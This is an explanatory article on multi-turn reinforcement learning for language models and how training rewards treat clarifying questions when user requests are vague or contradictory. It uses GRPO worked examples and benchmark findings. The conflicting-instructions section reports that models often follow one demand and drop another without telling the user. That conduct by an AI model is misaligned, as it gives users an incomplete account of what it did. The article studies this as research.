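# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models when user queries are underspecified or contradictory

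## What single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning optimise

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure assigns the action a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, after the models have learned to predict text. Usually, the model receives one message, writes one reply and gets a score for that reply. In real conversations, however, users leave things out of their first message, add them when a question or a bad answer reminds them, correct themselves, and sometimes make conflicting requests. Research on "multi-turn" reinforcement learning therefore extends the method to conversations, but the label covers training procedures that reward quite different behaviour.

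The *policy* is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text so far. Papers write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The *reward* is the score. An *episode* is one complete run, from the opening message to the last event that counts towards the score, and a *rollout* is an episode that the policy has produced for training. How long an episode lasts is a design choice, and most of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn training follows from it.

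### One prompt, one reply

The best-known form of single-turn training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the steps. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Finally, the policy wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raised the probability of replies that scored well, with a penalty for drifting far from the imitation-trained model. The paper calls this a "bandit environment", meaning that each episode consists of one prompt, one reply and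 one score.

The contractors had instructions to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. The most severely underspecified requests therefore had little chance of entering the data.

*Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that compares the reply with a known answer or checks that it meets a stated constraint. The reward is a fixed amount for a correct reply and zero otherwise. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics and code, where replies are easy to check, but it assumes that the prompt determines the correct answer.

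Much of this work now uses an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. PPO needs an extra network, often about as large as the policy itself, to estimate how good a reply to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a lucky score from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and compares replies with one another. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and reply $i$ receives the *advantage*

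$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in the reply gets the same advantage.

Take a complete arithmetic question: three people each buy a 40-euro train ticket and a 5-euro seat reservation; what do they pay altogether? The answer is 135 euros. Suppose four sampled replies give 135, 125, 120 and 45, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes it out, is

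$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The correct reply gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong reply gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If three replies had been correct and one wrong, each correct reply would have received $+0.58$ and the wrong one $-1.73$, so a correct reply moves the policy more when correct replies are rare.

The algorithm then changes the weights so as to maximise

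$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, which limits how much four replies can change the model at once. The last term penalises distance from a frozen reference copy of the model. If all four replies are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with identical scores therefore adds nothing to the update.

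RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from, but both maximise an objective of the same form:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big].$$

In single-turn reinforcement learning, a prompt $x$ comes from a dataset $D$, the policy writes a reply $y$, and the reward depends only on that pair. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes preference-based training of this kind as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one step. The prompt is the only state, and the reply ends the episode. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each token can be treated as a separate decision, but the user adds nothing between the first token and the last.

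### A conversation with a hidden goal

Now suppose a user writes, "Book me a train from Lyon to Paris on Friday." She doesn't mention that she has a meeting in Paris at eleven and can spend at most 80 euros. The model asks when she needs to arrive, and she replies that her meeting starts at eleven. The model finds two trains that get there in time, one for 95 euros and an earlier one for 60, and offers her both. She chooses the cheaper one because the other is over her budget, and the model books it.

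Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, write such an exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of decisions in sequence, in which each step depends on a state that the decision-maker sees only in part. With slight changes of notation, its parts are these:

- The **goal** $g$ is what the user wants: here, arrival before eleven for no more than 80 euros. It belongs to the state, and the model never sees it directly.
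- The **observation** at turn $k$ is the user's latest message $x_k$.
- The **history** $h_k = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k)$ is everything both sides have written up to and including that message. The model acts on the history, since a single message such as "the cheaper one" means little without it.
- The **action** is the model's whole reply, $y_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k)$. A question, an offer and a booking are all actions.
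- The user's next message follows the distribution $P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g)$. It depends on what the model has just written and on the goal.

After $K$ turns the conversation $\tau = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_K, y_K)$ is complete. The *return* is the total reward it has collected, in general $\sum_k \gamma^{k-1} r_k$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Wang, Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, because conversations are short, and give one reward at the end for the quality of the whole. The return is then that final reward, $R(\tau, g)$, and the objective becomes

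$$J_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,\; \tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\, P_U)}\big[\,R(\tau, g)\,\big].$$

For the traveller, $R$ is 1 if the ticket meets both of her conditions and 0 otherwise. Her opening message does not contain enough information to compute $R$, so whoever scores the conversation has to know her goal.

Papers set up the multi-turn problem differently. In *IntentRL* (2026), the goal stays fixed and the model can only ask clarifying questions. A separate program then condenses the dialogue into a precise request for a research agent. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the goal can change between turns, as when the traveller's meeting moves to the afternoon. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Beyond Single-Turn*, write the objective as a sum of scores over all turns, so training can reward safety or teaching quality during the conversation.

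Some authors leave the goal out altogether. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, take the transcript as the state and treat the user's next message as random. The two descriptions fit together, because averaging over the goals that the history leaves open gives

$$P(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k) = \sum_g P(g \mid h_k)\, P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g).$$

The apparent randomness in the transcript comes partly from the user revealing their goal $g$. Keeping $g$ in the notation is still useful because it shows that a reply can change what the model knows as well as what the user receives.

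### Three training set-ups under one name

Papers that call themselves multi-turn train on at least three kinds of episode.

**Single-turn RL on altered prompts.** *ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to delete one or two conditions from a mathematics question, which makes it unsolvable. The policy writes a group of replies, and another model sorts each reply by type. A request for clarification, a hedge or a refusal earns 1, and an attempt at an answer earns 0. Intact questions keep the ordinary reward for a correct answer. The paper's full title ends in "Multi-Turn Conversation", but only the tests after training last several turns. During training, no user answers the policy's requests for clarification.

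For the traveller, the episode would consist of her opening message and one reply. Suppose that two of four sampled replies book the next available train, one asks when she must arrive, and one asks whether she would like a window seat. The two bookings each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of $-1$, while the two questions each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of $+1$, so the window-seat question scores as well as the question about arrival.

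**Last-turn training on fixed histories.** In this method, the policy writes only the final reply to a conversation collected beforehand. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which the model does worse than when it gets the same information in one prompt. It applies GRPO to the last reply, with one reward for correctness and another for similarity to what the model would write given the full request at once.

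In the travel case, the stored transcript would end with the traveller's choice of the cheaper train, and the policy would write four versions of the closing message. If three book the 60-euro train and one books the other, the advantages are $+0.58$ three times and $-1.73$ once. The opening question about arrival gets no advantage because it is part of the input. A different transcript might show the model booking an afternoon train at once and the traveller objecting. Training on that transcript can reward a good recovery, but the objective does not make the hasty booking less likely.

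Mathematically, this is still a one-step decision. The history replaces the prompt in $J_{\text{single}}$, and the distribution of histories stays fixed as the policy learns. Gao and colleagues identify the weakness as *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the inputs a model is trained on and those it later receives. In use, the model has to continue conversations that its own earlier replies have shaped, and these may differ from the stored ones. The mismatch starts small if the same model produced the transcripts shortly before training, and it grows as the policy changes.

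**Multi-turn RL on conversations the model generates.** Wang, Chen and colleagues train the policy on conversations in which it writes every reply and a *user simulator* writes the user's messages. The simulator is a language model whose instructions contain the user's goal or problem. In their mathematics tutoring task, the simulator has the complete problem and reveals it piece by piece. The reward comes after the last turn.

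The four rollouts for the traveller are now four conversations that share only her opening message. In the first, the model asks about arrival time, offers the two trains and books the cheaper one. In the second, it asks whether she wants a window seat, hears "yes, please" and books a train that arrives at two. In the third, it immediately books an afternoon train, then switches her to the 95-euro one after the simulated user objects. In the fourth, it asks about time and budget in the same message and books correctly. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are $+1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$. In the simplest version, every token the model wrote in a conversation receives that conversation's advantage. Training therefore makes the arrival question more likely, because of the booking it led to, and the window-seat question less likely. It also makes every harmless sentence in a failed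 conversation less likely, so training on whole conversations calls for methods of *credit assignment*, which work out which turns contributed to success or failure.

Testing has a parallel division. Li and colleagues separate *static* evaluation, in which the transcript is fixed in advance, from *interactive* evaluation, in which the model's reply affects what the user writes next. The division often misleads people because a benchmark can contain long dialogues and still test only isolated replies.

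### From trajectories to single replies and back

*One Model, All Roles* (2026) recalls that reinforcement learning before language models was multi-turn by nature. An agent made many moves and often learned only at the end whether it had won. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour several steps long, and work on dialogue goes back to the 1990s. When preference training came to large language models, the episode usually shrank to one reply. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) observed that much recent research dealt with "single-step" problems. They suggested that this was because a single reply is easy to evaluate, whereas a conversation needs a partner, and studies with people are slow and expensive. To address this, they published eight text-based tasks with simulated partners. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed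 Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) trained dialogue agents on invented conversations, including some with a travel agent. In 2024, GRPO and RLVR renewed the focus on single prompts with checkable answers, while Gao and colleagues argued that dialogue should be treated as a multi-step problem. The two approaches have since begun to merge. For example, the method of Wang, Chen and colleagues can apply GRPO's group comparison to whole simulated conversations.

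### Strategic coherence

A policy has *strategic coherence* when it chooses its early moves for what they make possible later in the conversation. In the successful booking, the question about arrival time doesn't immediately give the traveller what she came for, but her answer rules out most of Friday's trains. When the policy then offers two trains, she mentions a price limit she hadn't thought to give earlier, and that limit determines the booking.

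A single reply cannot show whether a policy is strategically coherent. Another policy might send the same first message because it routinely asks about arrival time, then book the afternoon train even after the user mentions the meeting. Strategic coherence also differs from consistency. A policy that books the afternoon train and keeps defending that choice after she mentions the meeting is consistent but doesn't help her.

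Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, speak of "forward-looking strategies", and their training method gives the idea a formula. They score a reply by the result the conversation can be expected to reach after it:

$$\text{MR}(y_k \mid h_k, g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\tau, g) \mid h_k, y_k\,\big].$$

To estimate this, they have a simulated user and the model continue the conversation several times, then average the final scores. Because this takes a lot of computation, they cap the number of further turns at a window $w$. With $w = 0$ there is no look-ahead, and the score is an immediate reward for the reply, as in single-turn training. With $w = 1$ the simulation of the traveller's conversation would run from the arrival question to the offer of two trains and stop before the booking. The window must be at least 2 for the question to get credit for the ticket.

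## Underspecified, ambiguous and contradictory queries

The traveller who asked for a train from Lyon to Paris didn't mention her meeting or her budget. Other users may use a phrase with two meanings, make contradictory demands, or rely on a discount card that doesn't exist. These faults call for different replies, so a developer has to tell them apart before rewarding good replies.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, call a query under-specified when it does not determine the user's goal, meaning that $P(g \mid x_1)$ is below 1 for every goal $g$, where $x_1$ is the user's first message. Almost any message meets this definition. Even "What is the capital of France?" does not specify whether the user wants one word or a paragraph. Herlihy and colleagues therefore classify under-specification as critical when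 a good answer is difficult without the missing information, and minor when a good answer is still possible.

This definition also covers words with two meanings. Treating those separately is helpful because a model can list the possible readings of an ambiguous phrase, but a missing detail such as an arrival time has too many possible values to list.

### Six kinds of query

| Kind | Test | Example | Usual response |
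|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Could two people mean the same thing by these words and still need different replies? | "Book me a train from Lyon to Paris on Friday." | Ask for the missing fact, or state an assumption and proceed |
| Ambiguous | Do the words have two or more readings that fit the situation? | "Book it for next Friday," sent on a Tuesday | Answer every reading if that is short; otherwise ask which one |
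| Contradictory | Is it impossible for any reply to meet every demand? | "A direct train, changing at Dijon." | Point out the conflict and ask which demand to drop |
| False premise | Does the request take for granted something untrue? | "Use the discount card on my account," when the account has none | Correct the premise, then help with the rest |
| Fragmented | Do the messages, joined together, make one complete and consistent request? | "A train to Paris on Friday." "From Lyon." "By eleven, for 80 euros at most." | Wait for the rest, or ask for it |
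| Revised | Does a later message replace part of an earlier one? | "Friday, please." "Sorry, Saturday." | Follow the later version |

Early in a conversation, a model often cannot tell a fragmented request from an underspecified one. After "A train to Paris on Friday", only the user's next messages show whether they were going to give the remaining details unprompted. Researchers who study fragmentation therefore take a complete request and reveal it in pieces, called shards, so that they know nothing is missing at the end.

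Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), who study how customer-service agents recover from misunderstandings, instead class contradictions as ambiguous requests, along with sentences that have several readings and pronouns that could refer to more than one thing. They add a separate class for unsupported requests, such as asking an airline's agent to book a rental car when it has no tool for that. Users who make these requests have a false belief about the agent itself. Kim and colleagues want the agent to explain its limits and transfer the user to a person.

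### Hard cases

*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on instructions written by another copy of the model, and some of those instructions are impossible to follow. To identify contradictions precisely, it counts a conflict only when at least two constraints exclude each other. If some conceivable reply satisfies every constraint, there is no conflict, even if a tight word limit makes that reply hard to write.

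In one worked example, the user asks for a book review of at most 100 words in two paragraphs. The review must cover three plot points and their effects, analyse how two characters develop, and open and close with set phrases. This is difficult but possible, so the model should write it. In another example, the user asks for a text entirely in lowercase whose second paragraph begins with "Agreement". No text can meet both requirements, so the model should tell the user.

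The rule detects only conflicts in the wording. The traveller might ask to leave Lyon after eight and be in Paris by nine. These demands are logically compatible, but the journey takes about two hours, so a model needs the timetable to spot the conflict. It should then treat it like any other conflict, by saying which demands are incompatible and asking which one the traveller can change.

Vague demands cause a milder problem. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how models handle conflicting instructions, gives the example of an email that should be 150 to 200 words long and also "brief". The annotators rewrote such pairs because "brief" has no defined limit. A model should simply write about 150 words.

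In a simulated shop in the study by Kim and colleagues, a customer writes that she needs to keep her Apple HomeKit thermostat "but exchange it for one that works with Google Home". Taken literally, these demands contradict each other. But in the same message she asks to swap a keyboard and "keep" its backlight, meaning that the new keyboard should have one too. She may likewise want a thermostat that works with both systems, or she may just want the Google Home model. She probably has a consistent goal, so the model should point out the conflict and offer her the likely readings. Guessing would be risky because the shop allows only one exchange per order.

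In the scripted opening of that conversation, the agent acts on "keep" and offers to make the old thermostat work with Google Home. The customer objects. A second copy of the model then correctly identifies the contradiction and passes its analysis to the agent. In its next message, the agent apologises and asks for her email address, which it needs to verify her account, but does not mention the contradiction.

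A correction can also look like a contradiction. If the traveller first says "Friday" and later "Saturday", a model that joined all her messages together would find a conflict. The order of the messages helps to tell the two apart, as do words such as "sorry", "actually" and "instead". If she first sets a limit of 80 euros and later says that the 95-euro train is fine, she has changed her limit. If she writes both in one message, she has more likely made a mistake, and the model should ask.

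When a user clearly corrects a request, the model can follow the new version and confirm it in passing, unless the change would undo something costly, such as a ticket purchase. But a correction can make the request underspecified again by leaving other conditions in doubt. For example, if the user moves a trip to Saturday, the original eleven o'clock deadline may no longer apply.

A model may not know whether a user's premise is false. In another conversation from Kim and colleagues, a customer seeking compensation for a delayed flight insists that three people travelled. The agent replies that the airline's record shows only one and asks whether the others had separate bookings. When the customer insists again, the agent hands the case to a person. This seems right, since the record could be wrong, but the benchmark counts the handover as a failure because its scoring allows that step only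 for unsupported requests.

### Asking, assuming and waiting

Herlihy and colleagues sort replies by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty and how much work they give the user. A model can answer directly, hedge by giving several answers that depend on the missing facts, clarify with up to three questions, interrogate the user with more than three, or refuse. If a user asks "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a plain yes is worthless and a long list of dress codes is tiring to read. A short question about the clothes and the dress code would get the missing facts.

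Whether a model should ask or guess depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble a question would cause the user. She can correct the tone of a book review with one more message, but a wrong guess about a train may make her lose the fare and miss her meeting. She also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined underspecified software tasks and found that users could more easily answer questions about behaviour they can observe than about a program's internal state. It also found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

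Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants judged replies that contained errors. They later reported noticing the error in 40% of the faulty replies when the model had asked clarifying questions first, and in 50% when it hadn't. They also agreed with the faulty paragraph more often after clarifying questions (66% of cases, against 57%). A question may suggest that the model has understood the request even when its reply doesn't fit it.

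Developers' published guidelines leave much of the choice between asking and assuming to judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. One rule, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", was a guideline, meaning that users and developers could override it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* leans further towards assuming for agents, which should fill in missing details themselves while tightly controlling side effects in the real world.

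In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Words such as "genuine" don't specify how ambiguous a request must be before the model asks, so in practice the training data and the reward determine that.

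### How common such queries are, and how often models ask

Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and had a language model grade them. More than 23% were critically underspecified, such as a request for parking "near 72nd St" that didn't name the city. The researchers suspect that the share is higher among novices, since many OpenAssistant users have experience with prompts. When they gave such queries to GPT-4, it hedged and asked questions more often as more information was missing, but it still mostly answered directly.

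*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies what users and models do in real conversations, using logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models. It compares these with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which one person plays the assistant and another the customer. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, with reasonable but imperfect agreement with human labels.

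The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. The paper's main claim is that models clarify a third as often as humans. But the people playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate alone does not prove that models clarify too rarely.

The users' later behaviour is better evidence. In the chatbot logs, 18% of user turns corrected a misunderstanding, against 3% in MultiWOZ. The AI assistants gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. The chance that a user turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% for the first turn, but 30% when the previous turn had also signalled one. MultiWOZ covers a narrow range of tasks, and differences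 between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult.

Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later correct the assistant, clarify something, ask for more, or do none of these. A reply passes if it contains the kind of question the prediction calls for, or no question where none is needed. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, passed 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They passed on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the others.

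These scores somewhat exaggerate the failure. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, so a good answer that lists common causes and explains how to tell them apart would score zero. The prediction model is also weak. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the authors kept only messages on which it was right and most confident.

Newer coding agents ask more questions. Anthropic studied about half a million interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. A summary by the software company Cosmic says that when the goals were hardest, Claude stopped to ask a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to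 get diagnostic information in 21%, and to ask about a vague request in 13%. The 16.4% is not comparable with the 2% from chat logs, because it comes from harder tasks and covers more than requests to explain an unclear message.

Agents that ask more questions do not necessarily ask better ones. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long agent tasks and used a language model to judge the questions agents asked a simulated user. In trials with at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to 38% of the time, while Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, and in 48% of the trials where they failed the task.

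Results also depend on what researchers count. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request to the user for information, constraints or permission, even if no answer follows. It does not count doubts in the model's private reasoning, searches, or optional offers of further help. To estimate what asking could achieve, the benchmark replaces the outcome of every run that contains a question:

$$Y^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,Y + C\,F.$$

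Here $Y$ is the observed outcome, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the average outcome of three runs in which the same agent had the full request. This is generous because a useless question earns as much credit as a useful one, as with the training reward in *ICPO*.

### Conflicts that models can detect but seldom report

*ConInstruct* tests whether a model can find a conflict and, separately, whether it tells the user. He et al. wrote 100 simple instructions for six tasks, such as writing emails, stories and plans. GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then wrote up to nine more constraints per instruction, each of which conflicted with an existing one, and human annotators corrected the results. One instruction requires an email to have exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. Adding one conflict at a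 time produced 864 test instructions.

In the detection test, the researchers asked models outright whether an instruction contained a conflict. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of the conflicts it reports that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Answering "yes" every time would score about 67%, roughly what Gemini 1.5 Flash achieved.

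The researchers then gave six models the conflicting instructions as ordinary requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution and saying so in 9%. The Claude models acknowledged conflicts more often when requests contained more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies to requests with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six.

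The detection test shows that the models can find conflicts when instructed to look for them. An ordinary request for an email includes no such instruction, so GPT-4o may not have noticed the conflicts it failed to mention.

When models did not point out the conflict, they tended to follow whichever demand came later. He and colleagues checked this by placing the new constraint before the original one, and models then followed it less often. Following the later demand makes sense when a user has changed her mind, but within a single message it means the model drops one of her demands without telling her.

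The researchers prompted models to look for conflicts and ask about them, and tested this on 100 instructions with one conflict and 100 with none. The prompt changed the models' behaviour, but too broadly.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked although there was no conflict, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
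| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

None of the four models asked a needless question without the prompt, but GPT-4o questioned two in five consistent requests when given it. Although these models are now old, any reward for asking questions has to handle the same trade-off.

Training data often excludes unclear or contradictory queries. InstructGPT's contractors could skip very unclear tasks, and Ren and colleagues use an automatic filter to remove contradictory instructions before training. The filter's judgments match those of human annotators on about 80% of examples. Filtering helps with ordinary requests, since removing the filter lowered the trained model's score by 6 points on CFBench, a test with many constraints per instruction. But a model trained only on instructions it can follow is never rewarded for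 telling the user that two demands conflict.

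## Why a single-turn reward undervalues a question

Filters keep many unclear requests out of the training data, but a common criticism is that the reward also discourages questions. Users often leave out something the answer depends on. Single-turn training scores only the current reply, so a clarifying question earns little or nothing because it doesn't solve the task. Training makes low-scoring replies rarer, so the model learns to ask fewer questions, including ones that would have led to a better result one message later.

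### A formal version of the argument

Herlihy and colleagues state the argument in terms of a partially observable decision process, which is mathematically equivalent to the POMDP described earlier. If $U$ is the utility of the conversation to the user, the best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(g,x_1)\sim\text{users}}\big[\,U(g,\tau)\,\big],$$

whereas RLHF looks for

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(g,x_1)\sim\text{annotators},\ y_1\sim\pi}\big[\,U(g,x_1,y_1)\,\big].$$

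RLHF rewards a single reply instead of the whole conversation $\tau$. It also relies on annotators instead of users, and they have to guess what a stranger wanted and may guess wrong. Herlihy and colleagues add that annotators tend to like longer answers than users do, which favours replies that try to cover every possibility.

A film recommendation task illustrates the first difference. A simulated user has up to four conditions for a film, but the query may reveal only some of them. If GPT-4 recommends films, the conversation ends, and the score is the average share of conditions that the films meet. If GPT-4 asks a question, the user answers and GPT-4 gets another turn.

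Questions received no reward at the first step, but after the second step, conversations that began with a question did much better, especially when the user had revealed at most one condition in the query. Hedged replies scored below direct ones because the average included many irrelevant films. However, the simulated user answered every question truthfully and never left, while real users may be less patient.

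### What a question is worth

Suppose the traveller writes on Tuesday the 8th, "Book it for next Friday." She means the 18th with probability 0.6 and the 11th with probability 0.4. Given the correct date, the model books a suitable train 90% of the time. A ticket for the wrong date is worth nothing.

If the model books immediately, it should choose the 18th, and the expected result is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. If it first asks which Friday she means, the question takes some of her time and patience, say 0.1 on the same scale, and the expected result is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.80$. A single-turn reward gives the immediate booking 0.54 on average and the question 0, so it wrongly ranks booking above asking.

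She may not answer usefully, though. Let $q$ be the probability that she does and $c$ the cost of asking. If her reply doesn't help, the model falls back on its best guess, so asking yields

$$0.9q + 0.54(1-q) - c = 0.54 + 0.36q - c.$$

Asking is therefore better when $0.36q > c$. If $c = 0.1$, $q$ has to exceed about 0.28. If an annoyed user leaves without booking anything, asking yields only $0.9q - c$, and $q$ has to exceed about 0.71 for the same $c$.

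More generally, if the likelier of two readings has probability $p$ and the model succeeds with probability $s$ once it knows the reading, asking pays when

$$s(1-p)\,q > c.$$

A question helps most when the two readings are equally likely. If the traveller means the 18th with probability 0.9, even a perfectly cooperative answer adds only 0.09, which is less than the penalty for asking.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) and treats clarification as a special case. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

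The value of a question lies in better decisions, which a better picture of the user doesn't guarantee. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. The user's favourite airline is informative about her but useless for this choice, while her arrival deadline may settle it. They define the value of asking about a topic $z$ after history $h$ as

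$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h).$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected result if the model asks about $z$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^\pi$ is the expected result if it follows $\pi$ throughout, which may include asking questions.

Unlike this definition, the classical one assumes that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the answer, but a model in training may ignore it. If the model acts on the traveller's answer only a quarter of the time and otherwise follows its first guess, the gain falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. A low score for questions can therefore be accurate early in training and become inaccurate as the model learns to use the answers.

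Ignoring the burden of questions creates the opposite error, because a model can reach the right answer by asking far too many. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that deducts reward for questions, Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 often identified what the user wanted but lost much of their reward to these deductions and other penalties. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned high rewards with small deductions.

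How heavily a reward should penalize a question also depends on the user. *LHAW* told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting for questions, and in others that the user was very busy. The model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Compared with runs in which it could not ask, its average progress on tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the gain per question was larger with the busy user.

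Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* found that users who had answered them spent less time checking the reply and were more likely to accept an error in a part of the task that a question had covered than in a part that none had. In the traveller's case, the model still books an unsuitable train 10% of the time after asking, and she may be less likely to notice.

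### How GRPO treats the question

Suppose GRPO samples eight replies to the traveller's message. Four book a suitable train for the date she meant, three book a wrong one, and one asks which Friday she means. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 to each correct booking and 0 to everything else. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct booking gets an advantage of $+1$, while the question gets $-1$, the same as a wrong booking.

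If the reward covered the whole conversation, the question would be worth 0.80 on average. Replacing the 0 with that value gives the group a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. The correct bookings then get an advantage of $+0.85$, the question $+0.43$ and the wrong bookings $-1.28$. The correct bookings still score higher than the question because they guessed the Friday this traveller meant, but the same bookings fail for travellers who meant the other Friday. Averaged over both kinds of traveller, the question earns 0.80 and the likelier guess 0.54.

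The size of the penalty depends on how often guessing works. If a share $m$ of the group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the question's advantage is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}.$$

With seven correct bookings and one question, the question's advantage is about $-2.65$. With one correct booking, six wrong ones and the question, it is about $-0.38$. If every booking fails, it is zero. GRPO thus penalises a question more when the model usually guesses right. The advantage is never positive, so the model has no reason to ask, however unclear the request.

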